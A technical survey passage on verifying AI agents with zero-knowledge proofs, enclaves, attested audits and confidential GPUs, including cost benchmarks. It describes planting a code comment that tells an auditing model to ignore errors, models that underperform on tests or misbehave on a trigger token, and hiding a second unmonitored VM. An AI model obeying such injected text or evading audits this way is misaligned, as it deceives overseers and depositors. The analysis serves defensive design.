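FlashProve assumes that the model always outputs its most likely next token. Most agents use some randomness, and a proof that doesn't cover this randomness can't show whether a token was sampled at random or chosen by the host.

Sable takes the randomness from a seed that the host can't choose freely:

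seed = Hash(client's random number, weight commitment, prompt, settings).

For each token, the program hashes the seed with the token's position to get a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives "hold" a weight of 700, "buy" 200 and "sell" 100. A number of 0.75 corresponds to 750 out of 1,000. "Hold" covers the first 700 and "buy" the next 200, so the next token has to be "buy". The host gets the same result every time he repeats the run.

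The host can still refuse to answer and ask for a new random number until he likes the result. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals. For the trading agent, the host could also wait a minute and fetch a new price, which changes the prompt and therefore the seed. To prevent this, the fund would need a fixed schedule for reading prices and a public random value for each run.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, goes further and tries to prove answers produced by ordinary serving software, with floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. The method took 450 seconds of GPU time on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and part of the argument for zero knowledge is still open.

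Long transcripts are a bigger obstacle for agents. The model's attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the transcript's length. Sable proved four sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds but needed 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384. A sequence twice as long exceeded the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory. Attestable has a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and FlashProve handles only 1,024. An agent that reads a few long web pages can exceed all these limits. Summarising older text would help here too, but the host would have to prove the summarising step as well.

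Tools bring back some of the need for trust that the proof was meant to remove. When a zkVM proves that a tool calculated an average correctly, the verifier has to trust only the mathematics and the correctness of the software. A verifier who relies on a price fetched from a website must also trust that a witness to the connection was honest, as with Web Proofs.

### Enclave first, proof later

The fund can't wait a minute and a half for a proof before every trade, and a longer transcript would take even longer to prove. It could instead run the agent in an enclave, act on the signed answer immediately, and have the host prove selected steps afterwards.

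Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OSI*, a proposed set of standards for agents that hire and pay one another, treat enclave reports and zero-knowledge proofs as interchangeable kinds of evidence. They recommend enclaves where delay matters and proofs for models that are small or rarely checked. Their own prototype uses neither, only signed logs. A combination for the trading agent could work like this:

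1. The enclave runs the integer version of the model. For each step, it signs a report with hashes of the prompt, the seed and the answer, together with the commitment to the weights.
2. After the reports are public, a random value that nobody could have predicted selects some of the steps.
3. The host proves the selected steps, and the depositor's program checks that each proof uses the values in the corresponding report.
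4. If a proof fails or doesn't arrive in time, the host loses a deposit.

The enclave has to run the integer version of the model from the start. If it ran the ordinary version, a correctly computed answer could differ from the one the host can prove later.

Following an enclave's report with a zero-knowledge proof protects against a stolen Intel key better than the enclave alone. A host with the key could forge a report for an order he typed himself, but he couldn't produce a proof that the committed model wrote it. The proof doesn't keep the prompts secret, however, because the host could have read them before it was produced.

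If the value selects a fraction *q* of all steps, a host who falsifies *m* of them gets caught with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

With 5% of steps selected, a host that cheats once has a 5% chance of being caught, which rises to about 64% if it cheats 20 times. At Sable's overhead of about 50 times the original computation, the proofs would add about 2.5 times the computation needed to run the model. Because one false order can empty the fund, the host should also have to prove every order above a certain size, and the wallet should hold those orders until the proof arrives.

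A host can also prove only part of the computation behind a single answer. *NanoZK* (2026) divides a model into layers, links them with hashes and proves each layer separately. Many machines can work on the proofs in parallel, and an auditor with a limited budget can ask for only some of them. But a host who tampers with one layer goes undetected if nobody asks for that layer's proof. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) similarly replace full proofs with checks on samples, because proving one query to a billion-parameter model could take hundreds of seconds with the systems they considered. Such checks make sense for a stream of small decisions, where a host who cheats often enough to profit will probably get caught.

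## From known code to expected behaviour

Even if the fund's host can prove exactly which program and weights produced an order, the depositor still has to decide whether to trust that program with her money. If the code is public, she can read it or pay somebody else to. If it is secret, she has only a hash, and *Attestable Audit* points out that a hash identifies a program without revealing what it does.

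In an *attested audit*, a test program or a reviewing language model runs inside an enclave and inspects private code or weights. The enclave then signs the result along with a hash of the inspected code or weights. If a later output comes with a report containing the same hash, the audit result applies to the program that produced that output.

### Auditing secret source code

*Attestable Audit* combines a build inside an enclave with a second enclave that inspects the same source code. For the trading agent, the procedure goes like this:

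1. The developer builds the agent from source code *S* with build configuration *C* in one enclave. The build report links the hashes of *S* and *C* to the finished agent's measurement.
2. He gives *S* and *C* to a public audit program in another enclave. This program might search for known security flaws, feed the agent random inputs to make it crash, check a mathematical proof, or ask an AI model to review the code.
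3. The audit enclave signs a report whose program data is *d* = Hash(Hash(*S*), Hash(*C*), Hash(*A*), *T*, *V*). Here *A* is any private supporting material, *T* is the public test settings and *V* is the verdicts.
4. The depositor's program gets a fresh report from the running agent. It checks that the agent's measurement matches the build report and that the build and audit reports contain the same hashes of *S* and *C*.

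If the developer submits a clean version for audit but runs a different one, the measurements don't match. The build and audit programs have to be public so that the depositor can compute their measurements herself. Otherwise the developer could write an audit program that approves everything.

The strength of a verdict depends on the test. A proof checker can establish that the code has a stated property under stated assumptions, while a test with random inputs shows only that the code did not fail on those inputs. The developer can also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so the depositor should decide in advance which tests she requires.

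The prototype uses an Intel SGX enclave to run Bandit, a tool that looks for security flaws in Python code. Bandit would probably not flag a trading agent that quietly favours its developer's token, because that preference is not a security flaw.

### Testing a secret model

A language model's weights can't be read like source code, so an auditor has to test how the model behaves. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to keep both secret:

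1. The enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair and puts the public key in an attestation report.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts the weights with this key, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score in a transparency log, with signed hashes of the model and the tests.
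4. Later, another enclave loads the model to serve customers. It compares the model's hash with the audited one and shuts down if they differ.
5. With each answer, the customer receives a signed report that covers the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit score.

According to the paper's text, the signature in step 3 also covers the score, but the pseudocode omits the score, probably by mistake. An implementation has to sign the score as well, or a host could publish a false score next to a genuine signature.

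Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. They compressed the weights to 4 bits for the two CPU setups and used 16-bit weights on the GPU.

| Measure | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
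| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave hardly changed the scores. By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the audit cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on a GPU. The figure they report, 21.7 times, is the ratio for the processor without an enclave. They expect that a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

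A developer can also audit a compressed model and then deploy the full version, with a signed report that the compressed model was made from the full one. This is risky because a malicious developer might be able to train weights that behave well when compressed and badly at full size. The depositor should insist on an audit of the exact weights used to answer her.

Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would let each party choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then leak the weights and the questions.

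### Attested properties on a GPU

In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) carried out such checks in an Intel TDX confidential VM with an Nvidia H100. Besides test scores, their system can certify that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset, fine-tuned it, compressed it, or used it in a particular conversation. These reports share hashes, so a verifier can link, for instance, a fine-tuning dataset to a model and that model to an answer.

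Training data is often too large for the enclave's memory. It stays on the host's disk, and the training program reads the records in random order. If the enclave hashed the whole dataset beforehand, the host could change a record before the program read it. The enclave therefore hashes each record *d*ᵢ with its position *i* as it arrives, and multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime *q*:

*H* = ∏ *h*(*d*ᵢ || *i*) mod *q*.

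The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so the random order causes no problem. Including the position prevents the host from sending record 7 when the program asks for record 12.

The table gives the extra time as a share of the total:

| Operation | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, with data on disk | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with data on disk | 1.4–2.3% |
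| Testing them on MMLU, with data in memory | 0.9–2.5% |
| Testing them on MMLU, with data on disk | 7.7–11.2% |
| A conversation with 50 prompts | 3.8–11.4% |
| A single prompt | 45.5–66.4% |

The abstract claims less than 11% for common operations, but two of these results are slightly higher. The single prompt is slow mainly because the system hashes all the model's weights, which took 27 of the 43 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Omega avoids this delay by hashing the weights once and reusing the result.

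Zero-knowledge proofs are much slower for this purpose. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, a far simpler model than any of these. It also describes how, when a router chooses which of several models on a server answers, an attacker can manipulate that choice without changing the models or the code. The depositor therefore needs the hash of the model that answered her, not a list of the models on the server.

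Even a correct score covers only the questions in the test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model that behaves badly only when a certain token's name appears would pass every test that doesn't mention the token.

### A language model as auditor

A depositor may want to know something that no fixed test measures, such as whether the agent applies the same rules to all tokens. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts a language model in an enclave to answer such questions about private code. The model could judge, for example, whether a program implements the algorithm described in a paper.

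The code's owner first sends the enclave a signed list with a hash of every file. The depositor's software then submits a question, and the auditing model searches the code and requests files, with a limit of, say, 50 requests per question. The model can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else. The enclave and the owner both keep a running hash of the model's requests and the owner's replies, so neither can later change the record without the other detecting it.

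Limiting the possible answers protects the owner, because the depositor could otherwise ask for the code itself. She could still ask for a secret key one bit at a time, starting with "Is the first bit of the secret key 1?" With four possible answers, each reply reveals at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits of a 256-bit key. Four sessions could in theory reveal the whole key, so the owner should also limit the total across sessions.

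Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, which he treated as private, and checked five properties. As a control, he had it audit the wrong code for a paper. He reports that it distinguished matching from non-matching code. But code for a different project is much easier to recognise than a backdoor that its author has tried to hide.

#### How code can mislead the auditor

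A malicious developer can add a code comment telling the auditing model to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such instructions out, because the model has to read the files. He relies on the record as a deterrent, since it proves which files the model read. But the enclave encrypts the detailed log so only the owner can open it. The depositor would see a favourable verdict and might learn about the trick only if a court ordered the owner to release the log.

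The owner can also mislead the model without giving it instructions. His software runs the model's searches, so he could presumably leave a suspicious file out of the results. The model has the full list of files and could find the omitted one, but it may run out of requests first.

If the auditing model is public, the developer can also rewrite his code until his own copy of the model approves it, just as he could with a public guardrail. A partial defence is to have the enclave choose at random among several models after the developer has committed to the code, so that he would need code that all of them wrongly approve.

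Small models can run inside the enclave, but for difficult questions Rowstron's system sends material to an outside model such as GPT or Gemini, whose provider then sees parts of the private code. In the prototype, the owner supplies the access key and chooses the model, though depositors would be better off choosing it themselves.

A favourable review is therefore evidence, but not proof. Xie and colleagues say that reviews of their router's code make an attack by a malicious author harder but don't rule it out. The owner could also show the auditor a harmless program and run another, unless a build report links the audited files to the running agent's measurement.

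### Audits that repeat

An audit covers one version of an agent. A company that changes its agent every week needs recurring checks, and an enclave could do most of this work without giving the auditor permanent access:

1. An outside auditor visits the company, examines its systems and decides which questions matter.
2. The auditor and the company agree on a program that answers one of these questions from the company's private records. Both sign it.
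3. The program runs in an enclave and releases one bit a week. For the fund, the question could be whether any order broke the published trading rules.
4. The auditor returns from time to time to check that the live system still sends its records to the program, and to add new questions.

If the company disputed a result, it could submit further evidence to the enclave, which would reassess the case under rules both sides had signed. A public log of rejected appeals would show whether the company had kept changing its evidence until an appeal succeeded.

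The visits are necessary because the program sees only the records it receives. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that an operator could start a second confidential VM that uses a different model or skips the monitoring, and neither VM can see the other. She estimates that an operator hiding 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre could reach a computing limit proposed for an international AI treaty in about 100 days, whereas a dishonest fund manager would need only one spare computer to run a second agent.

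### The NDAI zone study

The verifier may be the agent itself. Stephenson and colleagues propose an *NDAI zone*, an enclave in which an inventor's agent negotiates with an investor's agent. The enclave releases the contract if they agree and deletes everything they said if they don't. The inventor's agent can then describe the invention in full without the investor being able to steal it, but only if the agent recognises that it is in such an enclave.

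*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tests whether language models respond to evidence of this. Bottazzi and Park became suspicious after an earlier experiment with the board game Diplomacy, in which models that could negotiate in NDAI zones formed fewer and weaker alliances.

In the new experiment, ten models each played the inventor's agent, and a buyer's agent asked for the technical details of one of ten inventions. In one condition the prompt said that the model wasn't in an enclave, and in another it said that it was. In two further conditions, the prompt claimed that there was an enclave and told the model to call a tool that checks the attestation. The tool returned success in one of these conditions and failure in the other.

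The researchers ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table gives the averages:

| Model | Told there is no enclave | Told there is an enclave | Check succeeds | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
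| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed more when merely told there was an enclave, although the difference was negligible for Grok 3. After a successful check, seven models disclosed even more, while three disclosed less than with the claim alone. After a failed check, all ten disclosed less than when the prompt said there was no enclave.

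To compare the effect of a successful check with that of the claim, Bottazzi and Park calculate

ARI = (*d*₃ − *d*₂) / (|*d*₂ − *d*₁| + |*d*₃ − *d*₂|),

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the scores in the first three conditions. A value near 1 means that the model responded to the check and not to the claim. Grok 3 has the highest value, 0.97, but it still disclosed little after a successful check. The index doesn't measure how large the response was.

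Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The second claim is well supported, but the first is slightly overstated, because GPT-5.2 disclosed more after a failed check than five of the other models did after a successful one.

GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell sharply after a successful check, and at least half of their replies in that condition disclosed nothing. The models may have become suspicious, handled the tool badly or reported only the result of the check. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

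None of the models ran in an enclave, and the tool returned prepared text instead of a real attestation. Bottazzi and Park argue that this doesn't invalidate the results, because a model can learn about its surroundings only from the text it receives. That is true, but the models that disclosed more after a "successful" check had believed a false statement. The experiment therefore measures how much models trust such statements and doesn't test whether they can tell true ones from false ones.

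### Agents that check one another

Suppose the fund's agent wants to send customer files to another company's tax agent. If the tax agent writes "attestation valid", the fund's agent should give this no more weight than any other claim. Asking a language model to check the signatures would be little better, because it may make mistakes and the tax agent may persuade it to drop an objection.

Ordinary code should do the checking:

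1. Before the model sees any customer files, a program requests a fresh report from the tax agent and checks the signatures, patch level, measurement and connection.
2. The program looks for an audit of that measurement and checks that it includes the tests the fund requires.
3. If a check fails, the program blocks the transfer, whatever the model decides.
4. If all the checks pass, the program tells the model which version it is dealing with and what the audit covered. The model can then decide which of the permitted files the task needs.

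The check should come before the model receives any files, because GPT-5.2 disclosed a good deal even after a failed check, and a model can't reveal a file it has never received. A successful check should also release the files automatically, without relying on the model to share them, since some models disclosed less after a check succeeded.

Like Aegis's client program, the checking program has to run inside the fund agent's own enclave, or the host could edit it. The tax agent can run the same checks on the fund agent before it accepts the files.

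## What the methods cost

When hosts run the language model themselves, most of the overhead comes from the GPU. The slowdown from running a model on a confidential GPU inside a confidential VM therefore matters more than the overhead of any single signature. Published slowdowns range from under 1% to more than 50%, mainly because of differences in software.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. On a B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100), Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured a large matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The losses arise between the CPU and the GPU, because every command and every piece of data has to cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced them on the B200, another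 Blackwell chip:

1. The CPU sends the GPU many small commands for each token. A command normally takes 3.45 microseconds, but 15.7 in confidential mode.
2. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, sends about 185 commands per step. With Qwen3.5-9B and eight simultaneous requests, a step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, and throughput (the tokens per second for all users together) fell by a third.
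3. Some serving programs copy each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode the copy blocks the program, and the GPU sits idle.

Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once, so that the GPU can replay it on a single command, and by moving the copying to a separate thread. Qwen3-8B lost 34–39% of its throughput without the separate thread, while Qwen2.5-72B lost about 1% with it.

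The models tested before and after the fix differ, though Asad and Grunseid describe the workload as the same, and a larger model usually slows down less even without the fix. Asad and Grunseid also report that the fix cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matches normal speed, so the fix probably accounts for most of the improvement.

The table compares their results with four other tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used H100s rented from cloud companies. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) tested the servers of Tinfoil, the company behind Modelwrap. NVIDIA published its own figures in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

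| Test | Hardware and software | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, vLLM | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues at Mozilla | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues at Mozilla | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B | About 1% |
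| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, standard vLLM | Kimi K2.6 | 30–48% |

The Mozilla paper reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it calculates them relative to the slower, confidential result, so they are the extra capacity a host would need to make up for the loss. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the 14 throughput figures in its post average a 3.9% loss.

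The lowest overhead figures come from companies that work on confidential computing and tuned their software first. Tinfoil, which sells the service, also published its bad results, which makes its good ones more believable. A host who installs standard software on a Blackwell server will probably get results closer to the bad ones.

### Model size, batch size and number of GPUs

A larger model gives the GPU more work per command, so the delays between commands matter less. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) tested this at Stanford with an encrypted chat, in which the user's computer checks reports from the CPU and the H100 before it sends any messages. When the GPU handled requests in batches of 4 to 16, a 3-billion-parameter model ran about 28.5% slower and an 8-billion-parameter model about 4.6% slower. A 32-billion-parameter model ran only 0.3% slower on average across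 all batch sizes.

The demonstration didn't fully meet its own security goal. It ran on Azure with closed-source VM software, so users still had to trust Microsoft.

In the Mozilla test, the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did worse than Mistral-7B. This may be because it gives the GPU less work, since it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token (the "A3B" in its name). Wang and colleagues also sent the two models requests at different rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

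Larger batches usually reduce the relative overhead, for the same reason larger models do. With Kimi K2.6, Verma and Drean found that the time between tokens rose by 118% for a single short request but by 49% for a batch of 32 long ones. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200. But the Stanford team found that the overhead grew considerably above 32 requests.

Using several GPUs adds another slowdown, because Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send one another. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, the slowdown rose from zero at 8 simultaneous requests to 5.4% at 64. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown at 32 requests and kept 94% of the throughput. Adding GPUs can therefore be a poor way to make up for the slowdown from encryption.

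The length of the answer matters even more. At 32 simultaneous requests, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.1% when it wrote 2,048 tokens per answer and 14.4% when it wrote 256. This is a disadvantage for agents, which often read a long web page and then write a short tool call. When Asad and Grunseid kept answers at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss on four B200s grew from 9.0% to 14.5%, though in a slower configuration than they recommend.

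### The delay to the first word

People chatting with an agent notice the wait before the first word more than the server's total throughput. In the Mozilla test, this wait grew by 21.8% for Mistral-7B and 27.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On one B200 with unpatched software and 64 requests, it rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B. For Nemotron-3-Super-120B at 16 requests, it rose only from 1,058 to 1,114 milliseconds.

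Confidential mode can lengthen the wait far more when a server is nearly full. With 32 simultaneous requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 20.8 seconds to produce its first word in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. At that load, the confidential server had reached its limit, while the ordinary one still had spare capacity. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity and then testing with real traffic.

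Agents with long conversations face a further delay. To save GPU memory, a server can move a conversation's stored state to the CPU and fetch it back when the agent continues. On a B300, fetching it back made the wait for the first word 131% longer in confidential mode. Yin and Wang reduced the increase to 2% by changing how the server schedules its work.

Attestation added another 2–6 seconds at the start of each chat in the Stanford test, partly because the client had to contact Microsoft's and Nvidia's verification services. For the server, attestation is a one-time startup event, as Nvidia describes it, but each new user who wants to check the server herself also has to wait.

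### Instance prices and scarce hardware

A CPU enclave can be cheaper than a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared an H100 with an Intel CPU enclave at Google Cloud's spot prices (discounted rates for spare capacity). For Llama 2 7B with small batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token. The difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU. A CPU enclave is therefore reasonable for a small guardrail model with little traffic, but not for the large model behind most agents.

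Small users also can't easily rent part of a GPU in confidential mode. In 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode didn't support the feature that divides one GPU among several customers, and only Microsoft and Google rented out confidential H100s for production use. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, customers using confidential mode get groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, so a model that needs five GPUs occupies eight. They had limited time on the server and ran most tests once.

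Suitable hardware may still need software upgrades. For confidential servers with eight Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA requires driver release 570 and firmware 1.7.0 or later. It also requires Ubuntu 25.04 on AMD machines and a patched Ubuntu 24.04 on Intel machines.

### Builds, approved hashes and debugging

The benchmarks don't measure the time people spend maintaining these systems. Every release requires somebody to rebuild the image, review the change and publish the new hash, and verifiers to update their lists, even if only one sentence of a measured prompt has changed. Firmware updates add to this work on a schedule that the agent's developer doesn't control.

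If this took an engineer two hours for each weekly release, at $75 an hour, it would cost about $21 a day, more than four times the daily price of the server that Jin and colleagues used for Proof-of-Guardrail. Releasing less often would save money but leave bugs unfixed for longer.

Debugging is harder because the tools that show what a program is doing could also leak its secrets. On the B200, confidential mode disables detailed profiling of the GPU, and some timers return negative values. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on a debugging mode to time individual commands. A careful verifier should reject a GPU in that mode, so developers have to reproduce a fault on a separate test machine. Measurements on the test machine can also be wrong. One early run showed a loss of 16% on a workload whose actual loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state and nobody had rebooted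 it.

### The methods side by side

Most of the figures in this table come from experiments described earlier. The table omits methods that compute directly on encrypted data, which Forough and colleagues consider impractical for large interactive models because they are 100 to 10,000 times slower.

| Method | Added delay | Money | Who must change their system | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
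| Model in a confidential VM with a confidential GPU | A few per cent when tuned, often 30% or more when not; 2–6 s per new chat | Extra GPU capacity | Whoever runs the model | Chip makers, firmware, the measured code, and whoever guards the machine |
| Container attestation | None per answer | Staff time for every release | Developer and verifiers | The enclave, its operating system, the build and the reviewers |
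| Proof of cloud | About 0.6–1.6 s per check with DCEA | Inventory and certificates, or inspections | Data-centre operator | The operator or the witnesses |
| Trusted shim | 2 ms per small request for Aegis's enclave; 25–38% for Proof-of-Guardrail | $0.192 an hour for Proof-of-Guardrail's server | Agent's developer, or the router's operator and clients | The enclave, the shim's code and the outside model |
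| Web Proof | About 1 s for the first message, 4–5 s by the 32nd | A notary and a lot of upload | Agent's developer and host | The notary and the model company |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a report | Minutes, usually once per restart | About $0.53 at Espresso's January 2026 prices | Host and the contract that checks the proof | Everything behind the report, and the proof software |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the computation | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens with Sable | About 50 times the model's own computation | Whoever holds the weights | The mathematics, the proof software and the commitment to the weights |
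| Attested audit | None per answer | About 48 times the price of a GPU audit, in a CPU enclave | Developer and auditor | The enclave and the quality of the tests |

If an agent uses Claude, its host can get a Web Proof without Anthropic's help, but would need Anthropic's cooperation to get a zero-knowledge proof of the computation, whatever its budget.

### A bill for 1,000 requests a day

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day. The first four rows use the prices and times that Jin and colleagues reported for Proof-of-Guardrail, and the last uses zkAgent's 99.74 seconds for one coding-assistant run.

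| Item | Per day |
|---|---|
| Small ordinary server | $0.25 |
| Enclave server | $4.61 |
| Producing 1,000 attestation reports | 98 s |
| Checking 1,000 reports on users' computers | 5 s |
| Producing 1,000 zkAgent proofs | 27.7 hours |

The enclave adds $4.36 a day, or less than half a cent per request. A single proving server would take 3.7 hours longer than a day to generate each day's proofs, so its backlog would keep growing.

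The calculation shows only the rough scale of the overheads because the workloads differ. An attestation report covers one chatbot reply from an external model, whose price is the same with or without attestation. zkAgent's time covers a whole multi-step run on different hardware.

If a host runs his own model, 1,000 requests hardly use the GPUs. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured with 32 simultaneous requests, eight B200s would write 1,000 answers of 2,048 tokens in about 14 minutes. The host would still pay for the rest of the day unless he shared the server with other agents. The confidential mode's 3% loss would hardly affect his bill.

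### Chat, rare decisions and short-lived agents

For a *chat agent*, the main drawback is the delay. The user's program can check the attestation while she types her first message, so she doesn't notice most of the 2–6 seconds it takes. After that, a well-tuned enclave adds little delay. A Web Proof adds about a second at first, which many users would accept, but four or five seconds per message in a long conversation would annoy them. A proof that takes a minute and a half is useful only for checking an answer afterwards.

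For a *rare, high-value decision*, the running costs hardly matter. If the fund's agent makes one large trade a day, the enclave server costs $4.61 per trade, and the fund can probably wait for a Sable proof if the price isn't moving quickly. The larger costs are reviewing the code and the possible loss from a forged report. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million to someone with a stolen hardware key is an expected loss of $1,000 per trade, so it would be worth paying for both an enclave and a proof.

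For a fleet of short-lived agents, startup time is the largest overhead. A confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start in Omega's tests, so an agent that works for 30 seconds would spend more than a third of its total time starting up. AMD's limit of about 500 such VMs per machine means that 10,000 simultaneous agents, each in its own VM, would need at least 20 machines, however little each agent does. Running multiple agents in one VM, as Omega does, avoids much of this overhead.

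Loading a model separately for each agent would add a long delay. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load on the B300 with the default software, and 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang rewrote the loader. Even 8.4 seconds is too long for an agent that makes one tool call, so the fleet should share a model that is already running. The agents should also share one measured image and receive their instructions later, so that verifiers don't have to approve thousands of hashes. Verifiers would then need separate evidence of which instructions each agent received.
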